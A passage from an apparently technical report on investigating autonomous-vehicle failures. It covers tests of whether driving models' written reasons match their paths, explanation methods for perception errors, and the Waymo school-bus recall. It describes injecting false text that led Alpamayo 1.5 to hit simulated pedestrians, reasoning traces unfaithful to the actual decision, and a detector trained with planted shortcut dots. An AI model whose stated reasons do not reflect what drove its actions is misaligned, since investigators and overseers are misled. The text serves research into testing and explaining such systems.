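| Model | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten to differ | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
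| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to wrong text, so the text's meaning had little effect on them. With Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the reason hardly changed the path, but substituting a contrary reason changed it considerably. An engineer who tested only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the text had no influence. The model probably relies on the images when there is no text, and uses the text to some extent when there is.

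Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak, because even the largest effect of rewriting the text is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a severe comparison, since the same rewriting moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They inserted text about a car ahead while the model drove along an empty simulated road, and in 5.9 seconds it travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own text. They then placed obstacles on the road and inserted text saying it was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, although it always stopped when it used its own text. When a stopped car filled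 the lane, the false text had no effect.

The text therefore influences Alpamayo 1.5 most where the images are least decisive. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as upper limits, because the simulator's images differ from the real footage Nvidia trained the model on. They also point out that when the text influences the path, it is better evidence after a crash, but a mistake in it can also cause a crash.

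Their results for ORION are a reason for caution when reading a model's text in a crash log. They found a passage of ORION's own text that shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, because its text and its path both depended on the same images. The obvious first test of a trace is whether the car did what the text stated, and ORION would have passed it.

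*More Than Meets the Eye?* found an even weaker connection between written reasons and planned paths in models its researchers trained themselves. Planning scores were 92.6 out of 100 both with and without written reasons, and 92.9 for a model that had neither reasons nor images. Without the car's speed, past positions and route, the score fell to 54.6. When the researchers swapped left and right in the car's recorded motion, the planned path switched direction, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasons still supported the original direction.

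These paths covered only three seconds, and over that time it is usually about right to predict that a car will carry on as before, so the models had little need to use the text. The finding still gives investigators another possible cause to check. A car may brake mainly because it was already braking, while the text gives a better-sounding reason.

### Changing the street

Engineers can also change the scene and have the model generate a new reason. Manalu and colleagues took 425 cases in which three of the models had named an object in their reasons, and erased that object from the images along with its shadows and reflections. The new reasons never treated the erased object as present. This is good evidence that the reasons depend on the images, but the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from moving right around a truck to moving left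 for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

They also compared stated directions with paths in unaltered scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This probably overstates how often the path contradicts the stated direction, because a measure based on the path's endpoint can misclassify movements within a lane when the road curves. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows a path labelled "nudge left" that ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right, although the car had moved left within its lane.

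Yu and colleagues instead had people compare Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and paths with the video and the road layout. They first rejected 50 of 150 reasons, mostly because the images did not support them. In 26 of the remaining 100, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. That left about half of the original 150 reasons both sound and matched by the path. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may be better. Only three of the eight reasons about yielding were judged reliable, though eight is a very small sample.

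Suppose a driverless car brakes hard approaching a junction, and a van hits it from behind. The model's written reason is "yielding to cyclist". An engineer reruns the model with nothing changed and confirms that the path matches the log. She then removes the cyclist from every image and runs it again. The new text no longer mentions a cyclist, but the car still brakes.

The written reason may still be true. The traffic light ahead was red, and the cyclist and the light may each have been enough to make the car brake. To separate the two, she needs two more runs with the light edited to green, one with the cyclist and one without.

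| Cyclist | Light | Result if either was enough | Result if only the light mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Red | Brakes | Brakes |
| Removed | Red | Brakes | Brakes |
| Present | Green | Brakes | Continues |
| Removed | Green | Continues | Continues |

Only the third row separates the two explanations. If the car brakes there, the trace included a real cause but omitted another. If it continues, the cyclist made no difference, and investigators who trusted the trace would study how the car responds to cyclists instead of why it braked so hard for a light. If the car brakes even in the fourth row, she should check its recent motion to see whether it was continuing an earlier slowdown. Because the path starts from random numbers, she should repeat each run with several seeds.

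She still has to test whether the sentence itself influenced the braking, so she restores the original images and replaces the sentence with "road clear, keep speed". If the car still brakes, the original sentence had little influence, though it may still have correctly named the cyclist as the cause.

### A trace as a lead

Nvidia says developers can "inspect, validate and trust" how Alpamayo 2 Super makes decisions (Nvidia). The evidence so far doesn't support trusting a trace without testing it. But defenders of written reasons can make the more modest claim that an imperfect trace still helps investigators decide what to test first. A planner may be tracking 50 objects, and removing each of them in ten runs would take 500 runs, but a trace usually names only one or two objects to start with.

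Some evidence suggests that a mismatch between a driving model's written reason and its path can mark a moment worth examining. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Their best automatic check found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. They also cite work by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo R1's sensor inputs and found that its path deviated 5.3 times as much when its text also changed. The text can help locate those deviations even if it didn't cause them. It also takes up little storage space. At ten reasons a second and about 200 characters each, 30 seconds of text takes up 60 kB, a twentieth of the size of the object list.

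Better training may also make reasoning traces more useful. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for reasons that began with what the images showed and in which each step followed from the one before. The model was 4 percent more consistent than one trained mainly to match text and action, and it responded 1.6 times as well to rare scenes that the researchers had edited. Consistency does not prove faithfulness, but the improved response to edited scenes suggests that the training changed more than the wording.

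Investigators who use a trace as a lead may stop at the first plausible cause, as the single agent in the Volvo study did when it stuck to the ticket writer's mistaken theory. An investigator who starts from "yielding to cyclist" should therefore also test a few things the trace did not mention, such as the light.

A trace is least helpful when the system has missed something. For the man with the cardboard box, it might have read "keep lane, road clear" until just before the brakes came on. The network could have failed to register him, or registered him but treated him as irrelevant. Nvidia's labels include only factors that bear on the decision, and the model seems to have learned to do the same. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a stopped car in the next lane 99 percent of the time when it was more than 20 metres away, but only 72 percent of the time at 10 to 20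 metres. To find out which happened, an engineer has to examine what the network did with the part of the image that contained the man.

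## What can explanation methods show about a perception failure?

How an engineer examines that part of the image depends on what went wrong there. A detector, the network that draws labelled boxes around objects, can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give a real object the wrong label, or put the box in the wrong place. Over several frames, the software can also lose track of an object it had already found.

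A false object is the easiest of these failures to explain. It comes with a box, a label and a confidence score, so the engineer can look for the pixels that raised the score. A wrong label involves two scores, one for the wrong label and one for the right one. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and sped up. An engineer would want to know what raised the score for 85 and what lowered the score for 35.

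A missed object is harder to explain because there is no detection to start from. The engineer has to supply the missing detection, such as a box around the man labeled "pedestrian", and then look for anything in the image that supported it or counted against it.

A lost track may be unrelated to the image. If the detector kept finding the man but the tracker failed to link one box to the next, the engineer should look at the tracker's code. If the detections stopped, she can compare the last frame with a detection to the first frame without one. The same comparison would also work for changing labels like those in Tempe.

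### Gradients

Many explanation methods for images produce a saliency map, a picture that marks which parts of the input most influenced the output, according to that method. The fastest methods use gradients, which measure how much a score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the basic version as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

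where x is the image and S is the score for a label. For a toy network with two inputs and the score S = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient is (2, 0.1), so the score is 20 times as sensitive to the first input as to the second.

The plain gradient can mislead when a score has levelled off. If a network's score for "stop sign" is already near its maximum, a small change in any one pixel may hardly alter it, even if the sign's red colour was essential to that score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a series of images from a blank one to the real one. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each number summarises a patch of the image, so its maps are coarser.

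These methods need the network's weights but little computing time. A plain gradient takes one pass forward through the network and one back, so an engineer could map a whole clip in minutes. The methods are best at explaining wrong labels, because a classifier gives each label a single score. Detectors output many boxes at once, with a position for each. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that on YOLOv3, a widely used detector, Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar type instead of the one they had chosen.

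### Covering parts of the image

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, D-RISE, needs no access to the inside of the detector. It extends RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method for explaining image classifiers. The engineer chooses a target detection, covers random parts of the image thousands of times, and checks each time how closely the detector's output matches the target. Parts that tend to be visible when the match is good get high values on the resulting saliency map.

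D-RISE scores the match between the target t and a candidate box j as

s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j.

The first factor is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second compares their label probabilities, and the third is the detector's confidence that the candidate box contains any object at all. Because the method multiplies them, one low value is enough to make the whole match poor. Each mask M_i gets the weight w_i of its best-matching candidate, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks:

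H = Σ w_i M_i.

Suppose an engineer applies this to the man with the cardboard box, using "pedestrian" as the target. To keep the arithmetic short, she divides the scene into four parts (his head, the box, his legs and the pavement) and uses six masks that each leave two parts visible.

| Visible parts | Overlap | Label match | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, box | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
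| Head, legs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Head, pavement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Box, legs | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Box, pavement | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Legs, pavement | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Adding up the weights of the masks that show each part gives 0.72 for the head, 0.66 for the legs, 0.46 for the pavement and 0.24 for the box, with an average of 0.52. The head and legs therefore support "pedestrian", the visible box seems to count against it, and the pavement makes little difference.

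Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000 masks on a grid of 16 by 16 cells. On a V100 graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per image for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. At 70 seconds a frame, 14 seconds of video at 10 frames a second would take 2.7 hours, which is practical for an inquiry but too slow for use in a moving car.

D-RISE is useful to investigators mainly because it can produce a saliency map for an object the network failed to detect. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such a case the network had picked up useful features and the failure probably came later, for instance in the step that discards overlapping boxes. A map with no clear highlights would suggest that the network had never learned the features it needed. Both explanations are only hypotheses.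 The method also depends on the weak candidate boxes that a detector normally discards, so an investigator who receives only the final detections may get a blank map for a missed object.

When a detector gets an object's label or position wrong, the engineer can make one map for the detector's answer and one for the right answer, then subtract them. Petsiuk and colleagues did this when a detector labelled a television a microwave, and the difference highlighted the surroundings. In another image, an umbrella's handle had stretched the box. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) describes a detector that labelled a horse a bird. The map highlighted both the horse's body and a tree outside the box.

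Random masks waste many runs on parts of the image that don't matter. Search methods divide the image into 50 or 100 regions and build an ordered list of the most important ones. At each step, a greedy search tries every remaining region and adds the one that most helps to restore the detection when shown and most weakens it when hidden. With 100 regions, this takes 10,100 runs of the detector. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by dropping unpromising regions early and comparing only the best few closely. For objects that the detector had missed, it needed about 2,200 runs with 100 regions, or about 430 with 50.

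### The smallest set of pixels that is enough

ReX applies the theory of actual causality to images. It looks for a small set of pixels that produces the same label when the rest of the image is masked. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes its two-stage procedure.

ReX first divides the image into four rectangles and tests which combinations of them preserve the label. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets a responsibility of 1, and one that needs two others gets 1/3. ReX then subdivides the rectangles with high responsibility and tests the smaller pieces the same way. It repeats the whole process with other random divisions and averages the results. In the second stage, it starts from a blank image and adds pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

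The original ReX assumes one object per image. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to detectors by masking parts of every detected box at once. This took 271 runs of YOLO instead of 2,071 for images with 10 objects, and 321 instead of 3,864 for images with 20. Like D-RISE, the method only requires running the detector on altered images.

Finding a part of the image that is enough by itself to produce the detector's output can help explain false objects and wrong labels. If the upper edge of a cardboard box is enough to produce "static object", the engineer has a specific lead. But Kelly and colleagues' version of this method starts from an existing detection, so it can't explain a missed object. It also keeps each explanation inside the detected object's bounding box, so it would have left out the tree that helped cause the horse to be labelled a bird.

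The pixel set can also be surprising. For one photograph of a whole person, Kelly and colleagues' tool returned just a foot. The foot alone was enough to produce the label "person", but hiding it would probably not have removed the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a version of ReX that finds sets of pixels that are both necessary and sufficient, which are generally larger.

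According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), a sufficient set may preserve the label with very low confidence. If the network's confidence in "static object" falls from 90 percent to 20 percent but the label still ranks first, the set counts as sufficient, even though most of the evidence behind the original confidence lies outside it.

### Lidar and combined sensors

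Masking also works on lidar, but the engineer deletes points instead of covering pixels. She has to delete them in groups, because a nearby person may return hundreds of points and losing one changes almost nothing. The method requires about the same access and number of runs as D-RISE. It is most useful for distant objects, where a detection may depend on a handful of points.

Deleting the man's points leaves a man-shaped gap in the scan, because the laser never reached the road and wall behind him. Real objects leave the same kind of gap, and a detector may have learned to use it to detect them. A more careful edit fills the gap with returns recorded from the same street a few seconds earlier.

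When a network combines several sensors, the engineer can start by removing one at a time. Camera, lidar and radar give only eight combinations, so testing them all takes very little computation. If the network detects the man when she removes the camera, the lidar evidence was probably good and the images outweighed it. But a blank camera image is an unusual input for a network that always had a working camera in training, so she should also try replacing the images with earlier ones of the empty street.

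Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found that removing the rear camera input from iPad, an end-to-end driving network, did not change the internal features they were monitoring. If a car with such a network changed lanes into the path of a faster vehicle, a clear rear image of that vehicle would show that the camera worked, but not that the network used the image.

*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) computes attribution maps for planners that use six cameras and measures how concentrated the maps are within each view and across views. The idea is that a planner relying heavily on one small piece of evidence may be about to make a mistake. An inquiry could use this measure to choose frames for closer study, but a planner that rightly focused on a child in the road would also produce a concentrated map.

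### Features inside the network

Saliency maps show where the influential pixels are, but not what the network made of them. Concept analysis tries to answer this from the internal numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as

x ≈ Dz,

where x is the list of internal numbers, D is a learned dictionary of features, and z gives the strength of each feature in the current scene, with most strengths set to zero. They then look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "car ahead".

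Motzkus and Bernhard did this for iPad and for GTRS, a network that scores possible paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights. They replaced features one at a time with their average values and measured how each score changed. Several "car ahead" features affected every score, and one had a noticeable influence on traffic-light compliance. The likely reason is that a close vehicle ahead often indicated a junction in the training data. A network that relies on this association might misjudge a red light because of what the car in front was doing, and an engineer who studied only the pixels of the light would miss the cause. The test used the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary traffic.

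Their paper also explains why a heat map of a single feature can be misleading. The feature may respond to lighting, weather or the layout of the whole scene, which a heat map can't display well. Or it may respond mainly to the car's own speed. In GTRS, the structure of the image-processing layers also tended to produce bright patches in the centre of the map for any feature.

The autoencoder is an approximation. The standard versions that Motzkus and Bernhard tried on GTRS reproduced between 97 and 99.5 percent of the variation in the network's internal numbers, but the driving score with them inserted ranged from 0.42 to 0.55. The lowest score came from a version that reproduced 98 percent. Small differences in the numbers can evidently affect the driving a lot, so an engineer should check that the network still makes the same mistake with the autoencoder in place.

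Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied the same technique to a network with one front camera. They sorted its features into four groups, which matched the intended route (straight, left or right) with 98.3 percent accuracy. This result is less impressive because the network receives the intended route as an input. When they combined images, routes and recent motion in different ways, about two-thirds of the variation in the features came from the route and motion alone.

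Their image edits are more relevant to perception. In one scene, they turned a green light red and kept everything else the same. A few features changed sharply, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. They then strengthened individual features to test whether those that responded to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian also made the car brake. The effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, where chance would give about 50, and the correlation was only 0.172. A feature's response to red lights is therefore weak evidence that the feature makes the car brake. All of these tests were open-loop.

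Concept analysis needs more access than the other methods, including the network's weights and a large collection of recorded driving. Training the autoencoder takes substantial work, but the company has to do it only once for each version of the network. The method is better suited to explaining behavior that recurs across many scenes than to explaining a single missed object.

A related approach, *LFA* (2026), skips the naming and uses a detector's internal features to flag frames in which the detector has probably missed something. It is trained on frames in which people have marked every object, and a frame counts as an error if any marked object has no matching detection. The flags could help a company find other misses in unlabelled recordings, but they don't explain why the misses happened.

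### Does the map depend on the network?

A convincing saliency map can be wrong, and people are bad at spotting this by eye. Adebayo and colleagues checked such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and making the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the trained network should change completely.

Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the check. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values in its map became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test image was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had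 randomised several blocks of layers. An investigator could easily have mistaken that map for a sensible explanation.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran the same check on D-RISE, which passed, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to other methods for detectors. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, so the map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

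Some studies check whether an explanation map highlights the object. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, for example, report how much their network's maps overlap with reference regions. In *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of a harbour seal detector, an average of 59 percent of the strongly highlighted pixels lay inside the seals' bounding boxes. Such a figure is useful for judging the detector but provides little evidence of whether the map is faithful. If a detector relies on the background, a faithful map has to highlight the background and would score poorly on this measure.

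### Deletion, insertion and planted dots

Two common scores test a saliency map by changing the image's pixels. For the deletion score, software removes pixels from the image, starting with the ones the map ranks highest. For the insertion score, it starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. Each score is the average strength of the detection over all the steps. A good map has a low deletion score because the detection weakens quickly, and a high insertion score because it strengthens quickly.

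On YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues report insertion scores of 0.56 for D-RISE, 0.46 for the plain gradient and 0.41 for Grad-CAM. The deletion scores for D-RISE and the gradient were almost equal, at 0.044 and 0.046, so D-RISE's thousands of extra runs improved that score very little.

Gu and colleagues compared newer methods on failures as well as correct detections by Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects the user names in words. The table gives insertion scores on a standard set of everyday photographs.

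| Method | Runs per object | Correct detection | Wrong label | Missed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward, one back | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Greedy search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,200 to 2,900 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Explanation scores are much lower for missed objects than for correct detections. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the detector assigned the missed objects low confidence. But even the best method explained only 44 percent of the missed objects successfully by the study's measure. An investigator should expect that a map of a missed pedestrian will often show nothing useful.

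The search methods also have a built-in advantage on the insertion score because they choose regions by almost the same criterion it measures. Their lead over D-RISE is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

Gu and colleagues' tests on classifiers show that the choice of question also matters. On images that one classifier had mislabelled, the greedy search scored 0.68 when explaining the wrong label and 0.48 when looking for support for the right one. An engineer will therefore usually get a clearer answer by asking why the network labelled the man "static object" than by asking why it did not label him "pedestrian".

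Planted shortcuts are a stronger test because the researchers know in advance what the explanation should show. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant and stop sign in a large set of training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. The detector came to rely on the dots, and on images without them its accuracy for the two kinds of object fell by 11 and 13 percent. When the researchers moved the blue dot that marked hydrants to an empty part of a scene, the detector reported a fire hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot.

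Explanation maps can easily pick out a dot because it is small, distinct and separate from the object. Real shortcuts are often harder to isolate. When the seal detector classified black ice as seals, the maps highlighted the ice, but they can't show whether its colour, outline or position against the snow caused the error.

### Covered images look unnatural

Most of these methods test a detector on images unlike those it was trained on. Its training photographs seldom, if ever, include a street with half its squares blacked out. If the detection changes, the cause may be the missing pixels or the strange appearance of what replaced them. Elimelech and colleagues describe black as the "neutral" value for a pixel, but black pixels can also represent a tyre, a shadow or a wet road, and black would be a particularly bad choice for a detector that confuses black ice with seals.

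Researchers have several ways to limit the problem. D-RISE enlarges its coarse masks smoothly so that their edges fade. Other methods blur the region, add noise, or use a generative model to fill it with plausible background. But the generative model may add something that matters, as can happen in a rendered replay. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits may have distorted their results.

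Another option is to retrain the detector on masked images until they are no longer unfamiliar to it. This is useful for comparing explanation methods but unsuitable for an inquiry, because the retrained detector is not the one that was in the car.

An engineer can check whether the filling itself made the false detection disappear by repeating the test with different fillings. If the detection disappears whether the engineer blurs the region, paints it grey or fills it with background, the filling is unlikely to be the cause. As a control, the engineer can make the same edit to an irrelevant region of the same size.

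### A stop sign on a billboard

Feng and colleagues cite a real case in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard for an actual sign and braked hard. The following investigation of such a case is invented.

An engineer has the recorded images and the exact version of the software. She first replays the drive unaltered and confirms that the detector reports a stop sign with 83 percent confidence. She then runs D-RISE with that detection as the target. The resulting map is brightest over a red shape on the billboard and dark over the rest of the street. To test whether the red shape caused the detection, she makes a series of changes.

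| Step | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the false stop sign | Brightest over the red shape | The billboard is worth testing first |
| Replace the billboard's picture with a plain panel, using three different fillings | The stop sign disappears each time | The detector reported the sign because of the picture |
| Make the same edit to a shop sign of similar size | The stop sign remains | Editing alone does not remove it |
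| Rerun the planner without the false sign | The car does not brake | The false sign caused the braking |

The map only suggested that the billboard was the cause. It could have been bright there because of the masks, or because the shape mattered a little along with something else. The edits established that without the picture, this version of the detector would not have reported a stop sign in these frames. They don't show whether the colour, outline or lettering was responsible, so she makes three more versions, changing one of these in each.

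The last row of the table applies to a modular car. In an end-to-end car, she would rerun the whole network on the edited images and check whether the path still includes hard braking. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce other researchers' example of such a test, in which removing a pedestrian from the image changed a driving network's decision from "stop" to "go".

One billboard could be an isolated case, so the company searches its fleet's recordings for similar ones. Suppose it finds 600 drives past billboards with a red, roughly eight-sided shape, and the detector reported a false stop sign in 48 of them, or 8 percent. In 600 drives past other billboards, it did so in 3. The fault then affects such billboards generally, and adding pictures of them to the training data is a sensible remedy. If the company had searched only for false stop signs, it would have found the 51 errors but not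 the 1,149 drives without one, and could not have calculated either rate.

The search is harder when the detector misses an object, because there is no label to search for. The company could look for frames that activated the same internal features, or use a flagging method like *LFA*, but people would still have to check the results.

No published official crash investigation appears to have relied on a saliency map, a minimal pixel set or an analysis of internal features. In the Tempe inquiry, deleting groups of lidar points from the recorded scans and rerunning the classifier might have helped explain why the labels changed. Uber would have had to run these tests for the investigators, but it could have done so without handing over the network's weights.

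## How can an explanation be tested once it has been given?

An explanation can fit every record of one incident and still be wrong. Engineers test whether an explanation is faithful to a network by comparing it with the computation behind a particular decision. Two other tests go beyond the incident. The first is whether the failure stops happening once engineers repair what the explanation identifies as the cause. The second is whether people who have the explanation reach the right conclusion more often than people who have only the evidence.

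Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses is an unusually public example of the first test. The company named a cause, fixed it and gave the date the last car received the fix, so outsiders can compare what happened before and after.

### A rule about not blocking buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought other incidents were very likely to have happened.

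On 10 December Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation, which involves two parts of the software. An existing feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new method for predicting other road users' intentions came with a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

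The repair prioritized staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but no correction to the predictions. If Waymo left the predictions unchanged, a car could still wrongly predict that it was blocking a bus, but would no longer act on that prediction.

Waymo could explain the fault this way because the feature and the prediction method were identifiable parts of the software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, though he doesn't claim that this caused these incidents. Waymo instead attributes the fault to a clash between a priority and a prediction.

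### Checking the explanation against the dates

If Waymo's explanation was right, the violations should have begun with the new release and ended with the repair, which the company installed between 5 and 17 November 2025.

It is unclear when the problem began. Waymo's first known case dates from 22 September, and the company tied 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September onward. However, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the city's school district filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. At least seven of those either led to no citation or led to one that Waymo did not tie to the fault. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of the nine happened before the August release, the release can't have caused it.

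How the case ended is also less clear than news reports suggested. The school district, Austin ISD, complained in a letter to Waymo that five of the 19 violations came after the company wrote on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The five violations are good evidence that the reassurance was wrong, but weak evidence that the updates did not work, because all five happened by 14 November and some cars did not receive the new software until the 17th. To tell whether the updates worked, an investigator needs the software version in each car, which NHTSA later requested for every incident.

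Later violations are harder to dismiss. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents, and opening the query does not mean it has found that the repair failed.

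*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the opening document, reports that the agency treats the total as confidential. The word "most" alone doesn't show whether incidents became less frequent after the fix. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the two months between the faulty release and the repair, and 60 in the following nine months of school. Most came after the repair, yet the monthly rate fell from 20 to fewer than 7. That would suggest that Waymo had found one real cause and missed others. The rate could also have changed because the cars met more buses, or because people started watching for violations.

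The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many such encounters each vehicle had had, but no figure is public, so comparisons with human drivers are hard to judge. Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that the company's record up to then was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

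In response to the recall query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is fairly strong evidence that something changed. Austin alone had been recording 1.5 violations a week, and at that rate there would have been about 30 over the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a violation can lead to a citation only if it is detected. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have automatic cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation. Waymo also did not say which change worked, so its statement can't confirm the explanation it gave in December.

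### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

One of the later incidents shows that the same violation can happen for a different reason. The facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that the NTSB released in March.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road. A remote-assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it did the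 same, and there was no crash.

The board has published this sequence but has not determined a probable cause. News reports went further. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars had prompted the Waymo's query, but the board's account establishes only that the cars passed first. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) even placed the Waymo behind the bus.

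Nothing in the board's account resembles the fault Waymo described in its recall. The car stopped, and as far as the published facts show, it moved because of the answer, not because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus. The November repair may have been working as intended. This incident disproves the claim that the cars had stopped passing school buses, but it doesn't disprove Waymo's explanation of the earlier violations. To use recurrence as a test, investigators have to sort later incidents by how they happened as well as count them.

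The agent's answer was wrong, and a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. At least three other changes might also have kept it there, so human error may be only part of the explanation.

| What might have kept the car stationary | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent answers "Yes" | The images on the agent's screen, and how old they were |
| The car asks about the bus and its signals separately | Other agents' answers to both versions, with the same images |
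| The software recognises the signals without help | Its logged confidence in the bus, the lights and the stop arms |
| The software stays put despite the "No" | The rule for weighing an answer against the car's own sensors |

If each change would have been enough, each factor has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the formal theory doesn't single out the agent. The question combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. A strobing light is also dark part of the time, so a still image might show it unlit. The board has not described what the agent saw.

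To help distinguish a careless answer from a bad question, Waymo could show the same images and question to 100 other agents. If 2 of them answered "No", the original agent probably made an individual mistake. If 40 did, replacing or retraining that agent would achieve little. Waymo could then test whether asking two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, reduced the errors.

The agent only gives advice, so even if the question to the agent was clear, someone at Waymo still had to decide how much evidence the car needed before it could pass a vehicle that might be a school bus. If a system moves after one mistaken answer, its requirements have a weakness.

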